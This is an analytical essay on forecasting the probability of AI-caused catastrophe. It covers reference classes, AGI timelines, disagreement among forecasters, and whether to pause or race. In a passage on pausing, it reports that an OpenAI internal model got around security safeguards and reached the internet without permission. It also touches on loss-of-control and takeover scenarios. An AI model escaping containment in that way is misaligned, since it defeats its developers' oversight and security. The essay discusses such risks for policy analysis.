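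Ten harmless cases also rule out very little. Freitas-Groff calculated that if each such invention carried a risk of about 37%, a run of ten harmless ones would still have a 1-in-100 chance, because 0.63 multiplied by itself ten times is about 0.01. He regards even the 4.5% as something like an upper bound, since the calculation starts from 50% and ignores how long humans have survived. On the other side, no such list could include an extinction, because an invention that had ended humanity would have left nobody to compile it.

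### Humans and the large animals

The highest estimates use humans' effect on other species as the reference class. About half of all megafauna species (large animals such as mammoths) died out between roughly 38,000 and 2,000 BCE, after humans arrived. If AI affects humans as humans affected megafauna, the estimated probability of catastrophe is 50%.

But humans are only one of eight species of great ape, and Freitas-Groff knew of no other that had caused extinctions, so the average great ape is responsible for 50% ÷ 8, or about 6%. Primates are also fairly intelligent, and averaging over their roughly 450 species lowers the figure to 0.1%. The three figures differ only in how broadly they define an intelligent species, and people worry about AI because it may resemble humans more than the other 449 species.

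Freitas-Groff averaged the probabilities from his classes, and the method of averaging matters nearly as much as the classes. With equal weights, the ordinary average of 50%, 6.25% and 0.11% is about 19%. He also used a geometric mean, which multiplies the odds together and takes a root, and that gives about 4%. Across all his classes, the ordinary average for fifty years is 3.75% and the geometric mean is 0.03%, a more than hundredfold difference.

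Friedman and Zeckhauser's two-urn example suggests that the ordinary average is right when one of the classes is correct and each weight is the chance that its class is the correct one. The average then follows from the rules of probability. It also lets the class with the highest estimate dominate. Someone who gives the mammoth comparison a one-in-ten chance of being right must put the probability of extinction at 5% or more, however small the other figures are.

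The estimates for control of resources are harder to interpret because they mix shares with probabilities. The shares include the 50% of land that humans use and the 44% of American GDP that governments spend, while the probabilities include the chance that a major invention transforms society. Freitas-Groff acknowledges that these are quite different but averages them anyway. He gets a mean between 16% and 26%, and is surprised that it is so much higher than the mean for extinction. This doesn't imply a 16% to 26% chance of AI seizing power, because people could direct what AI does with those resources. Some forms of "takeover" in his sense could also leave humanity better off.

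### When general AI might arrive

Most of Freitas-Groff's classes concern what superhuman AI would do once it exists. A forecast for a particular date also needs the chance that such AI exists by then. Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021) used reference classes to estimate that chance. It defined AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

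He began with Laplace's rule. Research on AI started in 1956, so by 2020 there had been 64 years without AGI, and the rule gives a 1/66 chance of success in the next year. The chance of 16 more years without success is:

65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81 ≈ 80%

This rule gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. But it would also have given researchers a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year, which Davidson thought far too high. He replaced the 50% with a figure based on four reference classes.

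| Class | Chance of success in the first year | How informative he found it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | 1/300 cautiously, 1/50 optimistically | Most |
| Technologies that transform work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| High-impact technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100 or 1/300 | Weakly |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

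Davidson chose 1/300 for the first year. After 64 years without AGI, the chance for the next year is 1/364, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is about 4%. He then repeated the calculation with progress measured by researchers' work and by computing power, both of which were growing fast. This raised his central estimate to 8%, with a plausible range from 1% to 18%.

A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* objected that it makes no sense to talk about a "first trial" at building AGI, let alone its probability. Davidson partly answers this in *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, a discussion of his work. Results under Laplace's rule depend heavily on whether a trial lasts a day or thirty years, whereas he chooses a trial's length and probability together. This makes the arithmetic consistent, but both choices are still judgments. He also conceded that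 his range may be too cautious because he knew AGI hadn't arrived.

Events since 2021 have undermined some of the inputs. Davidson cautiously assumed that the most expensive training run by 2036 would use $100 million of computing power, but Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than that. The conjectures had the best data of the four classes, but the data described people working without much help from machines. By Todd's account, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, cites a newspaper headline from that month in which a mathematician complained that OpenAI had "annihilated" his field. A rate of 1/170 a year is now a poor guide to the future, though it may have described the past well.

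Researchers' forecasts have also moved earlier. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the median date by which researchers gave AI an even chance of matching people at most professions was 2060 in a 2022 survey and 2047 a year later. In 2025, a quarter of experts gave AI at most a 30% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in 2026.

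Davidson's own estimate would instead fall, from an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 to about 4%, if AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2028. His calculation uses only the effort people have put into AI and their lack of success so far. It leaves out what AI systems can do, so someone who relied on it alone would think AGI less and less likely even as the systems improved. Davidson meant the estimate as a starting point, and this example shows how much adjusting it can matter.

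### Narayanan and Kapoor's three premises

Narayanan and Kapoor think no reference class is good enough for government to use. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a skeptic only by using past cases, a theory, or personal judgment, and that all three fail for extinction from AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor call estimates from past cases inductive. Past tosses are a highly reliable way to estimate a coin's chance of landing heads. An insurer's estimate of car accidents might vary by 20% depending on which drivers it counts, but that is accurate enough for insurance. Political events are harder to match with past cases. Tetlock noted that a Greek exit from the euro could belong with failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced currency conversions. Narayanan and Kapoor think that human extinction from AI is much less like anything in the past than a Greek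 exit would be. In their view, people can learn nothing from animal extinctions, the industrial revolution or deadly accidents about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

A deductive estimate comes from a theory of how an event happens. With asteroid impacts, this lets scientists estimate the chance of a disaster that nobody has ever recorded. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know how quickly impacts become rarer with size. Suppose, using invented numbers, that objects ten meters wide hit the Earth every ten years, and that each tenfold increase in width makes impacts 200 times rarer. Then an object ten kilometers wide hits about every 80 million years, and the chance of one this century is about 1 in 800,000. Physicists can also use data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would throw up enough dust to ruin agriculture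 worldwide.

There is no calculation for AI like the one for asteroids. Some researchers estimate the computing power AGI would need by assuming it is about the same as a human brain's. Narayanan and Kapoor find that assumption far shakier than anything in the asteroid calculation, and it has no bearing on whether people would lose control. Freitas-Groff's attempt to extrapolate from small AI incidents to large ones supports them. He fitted several standard curves to the deaths in a database of AI incidents, as astronomers do with impacts, and none passed a test of fit. One curve gave a yearly chance of zero for 8 billion deaths, and another gave about 1 in 10,000.

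That leaves subjective estimates, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They found that the reasons forecasters gave in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament were speculation anybody might offer, such as that AI might cool the planet because computers run faster in the cold. A forecaster could instead appeal to a good track record, but that is little evidence about one very rare event.

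Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion is narrower than their tone suggests. They largely agree with Scott Alexander that a unique event can have a probability, and write that "we don't object to it in principle". They also don't object to AI forecasting as research, and they accept that it may help companies. They object to governments using these estimates to justify policy, especially limits on AI development. They argue that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so officials must be able to explain any probability they act on. Of the three objections set out earlier, they reject (a), that no such probability exists, and argue for (b), that it isn't reliable, which they use to support (c), that it shouldn't justify public policy.

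### How far the estimates spread

In the 2022 tournament, the median estimate was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, but the disagreement within each group was larger than the gap between these medians. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, and a quarter said 0.25% or less. A quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too close to zero to see on a graph. Participants had argued with each other for months and could earn money for persuading others, but few changed their minds.

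Newer figures haven't converged, though many of them describe different events.

| Who, and when | Event | Deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI | 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction from AI | 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent, severe loss of power | None | 5% |
| Experts, 2026 | AI-related catastrophe | 2050 | 2% |
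| Experts, 2026 | AI event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | 62% |
| Superforecasters, 2026 | AI event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | 70% |

The 2023 figure comes from a survey of researchers, which *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares with a survey of the audience at a Harvard talk. The researchers' mean was 16.2%, over three times their median, because some gave very high figures. The audience's median was between 40% and 60%, probably in part because people worried about AI risk are more likely to attend talks about it. The 2% is from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), and the figures for smaller disasters are from the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which reports a survey conducted in May and June 2026.

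Individual estimates are higher, and often lack the details needed to compare them. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, has said about 50% without giving a date. According to a news report that Klainerman cites, Marcus Williams of OpenAI said 70% within three years, but only if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Someone who expects governments to act could accept that estimate and still give a much lower overall figure.

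Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, uses Hubinger's estimate as an example of making up a number to avoid thinking about a complicated question. "P(doom)" is the popular shorthand for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe such as human extinction. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that these figures sound scientific but have no data behind them. Writing within days of Hubinger's estimate, she also restates its time frame of a decade as "by 2030", which is less than half as long.

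### Replies to Narayanan and Kapoor

Defenders of forecasting reply that Narayanan and Kapoor make forecasts of their own when they say that limits on AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. That is also a judgment about an event with no precedent. A reader pointed out under their essay that uncertainty should apply to both sides of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict freedom. This rule is reasonable for most legislation, but it is less obviously right when the people who might die from an unrestricted technology haven't agreed to the risk either.

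Changes in a forecast can also be informative. Metaculus's pooled forecast that Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023 rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 45% by late January and 70% on February 11, two days after a news site published an article saying that Russia would not invade. Russia invaded on February 24. This is good evidence that wars can be forecast, but there have been many wars, and Narayanan and Kapoor already accept forecasts of that sort.

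Another example concerns two people who disagree about AI. A skeptic puts the chance of extinction at one in a million, and a worried person puts it at 10%. Both say they would be more worried if an AI cyberattack shut down the American power grid for a day. The skeptic gives such an attack a 1% chance and would raise their estimate of extinction to 1 in 1,000 if it happened. The worried person gives it an 80% chance and would raise theirs only to 10.2%. The example is meant to show that giving numbers makes it clear what each person expects, but the skeptic's numbers are inconsistent. A 1% chance of an attack, followed by a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction, already makes 1 in 100,000, which is ten times the skeptic's original estimate. Someone who had said only "extremely unlikely" would never have found this mistake, which is a further reason to use numbers.

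A wide spread of estimates can be informative, though Narayanan and Kapoor take it as a sign that nobody knows anything. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project that brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried group put existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the skeptical group put it at 0.12%. An official who learns both estimates knows that competent people differ by a factor of more than 150, so she shouldn't build a policy on any single figure between them.

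Having many conflicting reference classes is different from having none. Narayanan and Kapoor write that there is no reference class for AI risk, then say in the next sentence that this is a matter of degree. If it is, we need to ask how much the weak classes can tell us. Freitas-Groff thinks they are enough to reject both extremes. Among his classes, only the mammoth comparison gives a probability of extinction near or above 50%, apart from some product recall figures that are poor stand-ins for extinction, and few support calling the danger negligible. That seems right as a description of his list, but it limits the real probability only if AI resembles something on the list, which Narayanan and Kapoor deny.

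A reference class may also fit part of the question when none fits all of it. People can count accidents with AI systems, technologies that changed society, and cases of one group taking power from another. The 2026 figures suggest that using such partial classes helps. Experts and superforecasters differed eightfold about extinction in 2022, but their 2026 estimates for a disaster with 50 deaths are close, and the superforecasters give the higher figure. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to be about whether an ordinary disaster could grow into human extinction, not about whether AI will do serious harm.

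Knowing some parts well doesn't make the total precise, though. Suppose, with invented figures, that powerful AI is 80% likely to arrive, that people would fail to recover from losing control of it 20% of the time, and that the chance of losing control is somewhere between 1% and 50%:

80% × 1% × 20% = 0.16%
80% × 50% × 20% = 8%

An estimate of the total risk is as uncertain as its least certain part. There is evidence for every step of an asteroid catastrophe, from the impact to the failed harvests, but there are no cases of people losing control of a system more capable than themselves, which is the most important step in an AI catastrophe.

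### Reference class tennis

The argument over which reference classes to use predates the current worry about AI. Psychologists had found that people plan badly when they picture how a task will go. *Inside/Outside View* describes students who imagined when, where and how they would do their Christmas shopping and expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while a control group expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished three days before. People who take the "inside view" predict from the details of a plan, while those who take the "outside view" ignore the details and look at how similar cases went.

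The economist Robin Hanson argued that forecasts of future technology should start from similar past cases. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, replied that this leads to "reference class tennis", in which each side picks the class that supports its view. One side might compare AI to a new invention like electricity and the other to a new species like early humans, and neither can refute the other's choice. In a passage quoted in *Many Weak Arguments and the Typical Mind*, Yudkowsky wrote "I don't know what to do" about cases in which two people have reached different answers from different classes.

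The outside view works so well for the students' Christmas shopping because this year's shopping differs from last year's no more than last year's differed from the year before. Superhuman AI, however, differs from electricity and from early humans at least as much as those two differ from each other. Hanson is still right that a detailed story about how AI will develop can be as misleading as a detailed plan for Christmas shopping.

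Freitas-Groff accepts that "the playing field for reference class tennis is large", but he doesn't think the exercise is pointless. Some classes are more plausible than others, and listing them shows what a person has to believe to reach a given probability. Someone who estimates 50% is relying on the comparison with mammoths, and opponents can ask why the other primates are excluded.

Several writers propose that forecasters combine many reference classes instead of choosing one. *Multitudinous outside views* starts by observing that if the choice of outside view is subjective, it begins to look like "inside-views all the way down". *Model Combination and Adjustment* suggests combining many models and outside views, then adjusting the result. *Many Weak Arguments and the Typical Mind* goes furthest, arguing that enough unrelated classes can support a fairly confident conclusion even if nobody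 checks whether each one is appropriate.

That argument depends mostly on the classes being unrelated. Suppose each class is typically wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. If the errors are independent, averaging ten classes on a logarithmic scale reduces the typical error to a factor of about two, and averaging a thousand nearly eliminates it. If the errors have a correlation of one half, averaging ten classes leaves a factor of about 5.5, and averaging a thousand still leaves a factor of about five.

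Reference classes for AI are likely to share errors, because the same few people think of them and they all leave out what is new about AI. Freitas-Groff's table of extinctions caused by new species has 17 rows, but 14 of them come from four overlapping counts of what humans did, divided by different numbers of apes and primates. He sensibly gives redundant rows less weight, but weighting cannot make them independent.

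The weights given to reference classes therefore need reasons, and the most useful reasons are about causes. Freitas-Groff thinks the figures for asteroids and supernovas are too low for AI because an asteroid doesn't pursue goals, and killing everyone is harder to do by accident than on purpose. He also notes that humans seem to have wiped out 62% to 80% of the megafauna in the Americas and Australia, where they arrived suddenly, but only 11% to 26% in Africa and Eurasia, where they didn't. If the suddenness explains the difference, forecasters have more useful questions to debate than whether AI is more like electricity or early humans. They can ask how quickly AI will become more capable than people, and whether anyone will have time to adapt.

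## Pausing or racing: probabilities that depend on the choice

Two people can agree that advanced AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and still disagree about pausing, because they may disagree about how much a pause would change that chance. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, rejects treating the risk as fixed, like a roll of "grim cosmic dice", and argues that it depends on how people build and govern the technology.

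Someone choosing between pausing and continuing therefore needs two probabilities. On an expected-value view, they should pause if:

(chance if continuing − chance if pausing) × loss from catastrophe > cost of pausing

The cost of a pause includes delayed medicines, lost income and anything else lost by pausing. If a pause might make catastrophe more likely by letting a reckless rival take the lead, that effect belongs in the probability of catastrophe. Adding it to the cost as well would count it twice.

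Whether to pause depends on how much a pause would lower the risk of catastrophe, so even a perfectly accurate estimate of total risk wouldn't settle the choice. Suppose a catastrophe would be 100 times as bad as a pause. A pause is then worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than one percentage point. Someone who puts the risk at 50% but thinks a pause would change nothing should continue, while someone who puts it at 3% and thinks a pause would bring it down to 1% should pause.

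The two probabilities also have to reflect what a pause causes. Companies, like governments, may pause only after something has gone wrong. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September 2026 after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. The delay was a reason to worry about OpenAI's models, but it didn't make them more dangerous.

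### What would have happened anyway

Anthropic announced a delay of its own in November. Amodei says no incident prompted it. He wanted time to improve the security of the company's models and their alignment, meaning how reliably they act as their developers intend. But both are also ordinary product work. Customers want a model that follows instructions and doesn't deceive them, and a company has commercial reasons to stop thieves from copying its most valuable asset. Anthropic would have done some of this work in those weeks even without a delay.

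Suppose, with invented figures, that ordinary work would have lowered the risk from the next model from 10% to 9%, and that with the delay it falls to 8.5%. Only half a percentage point of the drop is due to the delay. But nobody can observe the 9%. Every leading developer has had commercial reasons to make its models behave well, so there is no group of developers without such reasons to compare them with.

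The mistake can also be to overestimate the effect of a pause. Safety researchers get much of their money from the sale of AI products, and they learn a lot by studying the newest models. A pause that cut off both the money and the new models might slow safety work below its ordinary pace, and then the true effect would be smaller than estimated, or even negative.

### An illustrative calculation

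The figures in this example are illustrative. A catastrophe is a loss of 100, a pause is a loss of 1, and the chance of catastrophe is 10% if development continues. An official can compare a pause with past cases of agreed restraint, which suggest that it would lower the chance to 6%, or with cases in which rivals overtook whoever held back, which suggest that it would raise the chance to 11%.

| Choice | Chance of catastrophe | Expected value |
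|---|---|---|
| Continue | 10% | −10 |
| Pause, if restraint holds | 6% | −6 − 1 = −7 |
| Pause, if rivals overtake | 11% | −11 − 1 = −12 |

The reference class problem usually leaves people unsure how large a number is. Here the choice of class changes the sign of the effect, so it decides whether pausing is good or bad. If the official gives the restraint class a weight of w, pausing is better when:

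−7w − 12(1 − w) > −10

which means that w is above 40%. That figure depends on the cost. If pausing cost 3 instead of 1, the weight would have to be above 80%.

Finding out which class fits would be worth a lot. At a weight of exactly 40%, both choices have an expected value of −10. If the official could learn the answer first, she would pause only if restraint was going to hold:

0.4 × (−7) + 0.6 × (−10) = −8.8

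The knowledge is worth 1.2, which is more than the whole pause costs.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), lists more than a dozen ways a pause can make things worse. Work might move to less scrupulous developers, or into the military if the rules exempt it. Chips and better methods might pile up during the pause and then produce a sudden jump in AI capabilities when it ends. A pause that comes too early might look pointless and make people unwilling to pause later.

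He thinks the danger of a pause depends on who pauses. A company that uses up part of its lead needs no new enforcement agency, and its pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium can last longer, but it is harder to end and may push the work into secret military projects. An agreement between states could close those loopholes, but it might become permanent or require a dangerous amount of surveillance. The official's two classes are therefore too coarse, and she would do better to look at past cases one by one.

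### When people held back

In July 1974 a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues worldwide to stop certain experiments that moved genes between organisms, because nobody knew whether the results could spread disease. Scientists seem to have complied. In February 1975 about 140 of them met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work with precautions. Authorities relaxed those precautions as the feared harm failed to appear. Few precedents for a pause are better, because this one was short and voluntary and ended when people had thought through the risks. But the scientists were a small profession putting off work that hardly anyone was selling yet, while AI companies already have revenue, investors and rivals to worry about.

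Restraint has lasted longer for human cloning. Scottish researchers announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1997, many countries then banned cloning babies, and there is still no confirmed case. Human cloning is probably possible, since Chinese scientists announced cloned monkeys in 2018. But few people want a cloned child, whereas almost everybody can find a use for a more capable AI. Most cloning attempts also fail (Dolly was the only lamb from 277 reconstructed eggs), and a country gains no power over its neighbors by allowing the practice.

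The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is harder to assign to a class. The United States had given up its offensive program in 1969. The Soviet Union signed the convention, which provided for no inspections, and then secretly expanded its own program, as Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992. The treaty was a success if we count biological wars, but a failure if we count violations. For AI, violations may matter more. Stored anthrax does little harm unless someone uses it or it leaks, as it did in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk in 1979, killing more than 60 people. An AI that its secret developers couldn't control might do far more damage without anyone deciding to use it.

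Nuclear arms control worked better once treaties limited warheads as well as missile launchers. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union froze their numbers of launchers, and both then put more warheads on each missile. Later treaties limited warheads too, and the world total fell from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000. A limit on computing power could have the same weakness as the limit on launchers, because developers could put more effort into algorithms, which are harder for inspectors to find than large data centers. The nuclear treaties also limited weapons that both sides already had, while a pause is meant to prevent something that doesn't exist yet.

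The AI researcher Katja Grace argued in a 2022 essay that people turn down useful technologies more often than technologists assume. Her examples include cloning, genetic changes to human beings, geoengineering, and a vaccine against strep A, which American regulators kept out of human trials for decades. Her list is good evidence against the claim that people never hold back a valuable technology, but it can't provide a base rate. That would require a full list of the technologies that tempted people, which nobody has. Grace's list covers only the ones people resisted, and timelines of inventions omit those. Also, in most of her cases, regulators or a profession could hold back without fearing what a rival would do in the meantime.

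### When rivals raced

In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship so much better than earlier ones that it made them obsolete, including Britain's own. Britain's lead in older ships now counted for little, so Germany could compete almost from an even start. In 1909 a rumor that Germany was secretly speeding up its shipbuilding led the British government to order eight battleships instead of the four it had planned. The extra German ships didn't appear. Yet it isn't clear that Britain should have held back in 1906, since the American and Japanese navies were already working on similar designs.

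American intelligence made a larger error in the late 1950s, when it thought the Soviet Union might soon have hundreds of intercontinental missiles. John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on closing this "missile gap". By September 1961 the estimate had fallen to 10 to 25 launchers, and historians now put the real number at four. The United States still deployed about a thousand Minuteman missiles.

Fear of a German bomb also drove the Manhattan Project, although by 1942 Germany had given up trying to build one for the war. The project continued after Allied investigators found this out in late 1944, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left because of the discovery. Soviet spies had copied the American design, and the American monopoly ended after four years, when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

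In all three races the leading country overestimated its rival, which is a reason to doubt claims that a competitor is about to pull ahead. It isn't a strong reason, because historians remember false alarms partly for being false, and the Soviet biological program shows that governments can underestimate rivals too. The gap in AI is also easier to measure than the missile gap was in 1960, because companies release their models and anyone can test them.

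AI differs from these weapons in two ways, one that strengthens the case for racing and one that strengthens the case for pausing. A lead in battleships or bombs shrank as others copied it, but a lead in AI might grow if the systems speed up their own development, which would make falling behind more dangerous than it was for any navy. But the first developer of a very powerful AI might be unable to control it, a risk that battleships didn't pose. In that case winning the race would bring no advantage, and rivals who understood this would have a reason to stop that Britain and Germany never had.

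### How much time a delay buys

It is easier to estimate how long a pause delays AI than how much it lowers the risk, and recent estimates of the delay are small. Anthropic postponed its next model's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from an enormous body of text, by at least six weeks. Amodei calls this delay very substantial in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). He writes that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

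The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, put the delay into its model. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that six weeks without pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate. Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. A waiting period, during which a company may not use a new model for research on better AI, does more:

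| Wait for each new model | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI does nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days (Anthropic's experiment) | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days (Amodei's proposal for a law) | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The figures for the longer wait generously assume that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. Gould and Bostock (2026) use the same group's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and find that a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days. They explain that researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the one they are waiting for.

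The dates behind these estimates are sensitive to modeling assumptions. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) starts from the AI Futures model but assumes that AI improves more slowly at judging whether a research result has real value. AI that can do nearly all white-collar work then arrives in February 2029, rather than June 2027 with the faster improvement that the AI Futures Project assumes. The difference between two runs of one model may be more reliable than either date, because some errors affect both runs equally. But an error about how much AI speeds up its own development would also affect the difference.

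We also have to convert days of delay into a change in probability. If, for illustration, each extra three months of preparation lowers the risk by one percentage point, a delay of two and a half days lowers it by about 0.03 points. This counts only the extra time, but Anthropic delayed mainly to make one particular model safer and harder to steal. If that work succeeded, it could matter more than the two and a half days.

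Critics want AI companies to slow down far more than Amodei has offered. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the companies to someone driving at 90 kilometers an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks Amodei has offered to slow to 85, when the driver should stop. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence to 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

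Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because he expects powerful AI to bring great benefits and thinks authoritarian states must not build it first. Lifland replies that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so it probably requires an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, try hard to negotiate an agreement, and resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless. In the illustrative example, this amounts to giving agreed restraint a high enough probability to be worth pursuing, while Amodei gives it a lower one.

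### Counting the people who die while waiting

Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a superintelligence that stayed under control could prevent most of those deaths by curing disease and aging. He assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and about 1,400 with it, the life expectancy of someone who kept a healthy 20-year-old's risk of death forever. Launching at once, with a chance x of killing everyone, lengthens the average life if:

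(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

so any risk below 97% would be acceptable. That result depends almost entirely on the 1,400. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the condition would be (1 − x) × 60 > 40, and the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

Few people think the only options are launching now and never launching, so Bostrom also asks how long to wait while safety research lowers the risk. Waiting another year makes sense as long as the risk falls by more in that year than people lose by dying in the meantime. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls each year by a fixed share of its current level. With Bostrom's life expectancies, the best waiting times are:

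| Yearly fall in the risk | Best wait |
|---|---|
| 1% | none |
| 10% | about 9 years |
| 50% | about 4 years |
| 90% | about 20 months |

Bostrom finds throughout his results that waiting is pointless if safety research progresses very slowly, and that a long wait is unnecessary if it progresses very fast. Two people could agree that the risk is 50%, yet one could recommend launching today and the other in nine years, only because they disagree about how fast safety research will progress.

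His simplification also overstates the harm of short delays. He converts an average of 40 remaining years of life into a constant 2.5% (1-in-40) chance of dying each year. But about 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is only about 0.75% of the world's population because so many people are young. With a 0.75% death rate, the best delay when the risk halves each year is nearly six years instead of four.

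Bostrom's reasoning doesn't count against Anthropic's delay. If superintelligence would end nearly all deaths, postponing it by two and a half days would lead to about 425,000 deaths, or one person in 19,000. The delay is then worthwhile if it lowers the chance of everyone dying by more than 0.005 percentage points, and the illustrative reduction of 0.03 points is more than five times that.

Bostrom thinks the best time for a pause is after developers have a system capable enough to launch but before they release it widely. Researchers could then test the actual system, and he expects very rapid progress on safety for weeks or months, followed by slower gains. In several of his scenarios, the best plan is to speed up now to have time for a pause later. This would be a bad plan if the companies that sped up ended up too close together to stop, and he says leads are now only a few months long.

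Bostrom's calculation in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* counts only people alive today. Extinction would also prevent all later generations, so someone who cares about them has a much larger loss to weigh against the same harm from waiting, and might accept a delay of many decades. At the start of the online version, Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers and says he left this wider perspective for later work.

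### Can a chooser give odds on its own choice?

A forecast of total risk, like the 20% for an AI treaty, averages the risks under different choices, weighted by how likely each choice is. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of catastrophe at 12% without a pause and 4% with one, and thinks a pause is 25% likely. Her forecast of total risk will be 10%. A government that used this 10% as the risk of continuing without a pause would underestimate that risk. The government might instead try to use its own probability of pausing, but some philosophers doubt that it makes sense for a decision-maker to assign probabilities to a choice it is still making.

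Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that the probabilities people assign to their own acts play no role in choosing between those acts. People need to know what each act would lead to and how much they would like the result. The condition for pausing supports him, because it doesn't include the chance that the government will pause.

Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, makes a related argument from betting. Suppose a government prefers pausing to continuing, and someone offers it a ticket that pays $1 if it pauses. It should be willing to pay even 99 cents, because it can pause and collect the dollar. If betting prices measure credences, the government must be certain that it will pause. But then continuing is no longer a real possibility, and the government has nothing left to decide. Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?*, explains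 that willingness to make such a bet depends on the net gain and on how much the chooser likes the option, not on the odds. Levi thinks a probability for one's own choice is useless for making that choice, though not incoherent.

Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, blames the betting test instead. He is very confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if he stood to win a million dollars by doing so, he would probably lie awake in a panic, so the bet changes what it is supposed to measure. He also thinks that a ban on credences about one's own current choices would absurdly rule out other credences. If he is choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, and is sure that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq, he could have no credence about whether she will worry.

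Hájek seems right that people can have these probabilities, and Levi and Spohn seem right that nobody needs one to compare pausing with continuing today. But a government does need probabilities for what it will do later. A ten-year pause works only if later leaders keep it, and today's leaders can't make that choice for them. In the illustrative example, a pause that lasts lowers the risk to 6% and one that a later government abandons raises it to 11%, so pausing is worthwhile only if the pause has more than a 40% chance of lasting. Levi doesn't object to that kind of forecast, because the government making it isn't the one that will decide.

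### Forecasts that rivals read

A probability can also change the behavior it describes once rivals read it. Suppose two countries each choose between holding back and racing, with these invented results for the country that is choosing:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −10 |
| Race | −2 | −6 |

If q is the chance that the rival holds back, then holding back is better when:

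−10(1 − q) > −2q − 6(1 − q)

which means that q is above two thirds. Now suppose both governments trust a public forecast. If it gives each country a 70% chance of holding back, both will hold back. If it gives 60%, both will race. The forecaster can't solve this by being more careful, because a forecast of 0% and a forecast of 100% would both come true.

Hájek mentions that the philosopher Brian Skyrms has modeled arms races with this kind of process. In Skyrms's account, people start with credences about what they will do, work out which option looks better given those credences, shift toward it, and repeat until their credences settle. In the example, a starting credence slightly above two thirds leads to restraint and one slightly below leads to a race, so a small initial error can decide the outcome.

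The missile gap is an example of a wrong forecast having this effect, since exaggerated American fears of Soviet missiles contributed to a large American missile buildup. An official in Washington or Beijing who reads that an AI treaty has a 19% chance might likewise conclude that the other side isn't serious and stop trying. Published odds of catastrophe might persuade rivals that everyone has a reason to stop, but they could also intensify the competition. Bostrom warns that campaigning for a pause can do this by drawing attention to how powerful the technology is.

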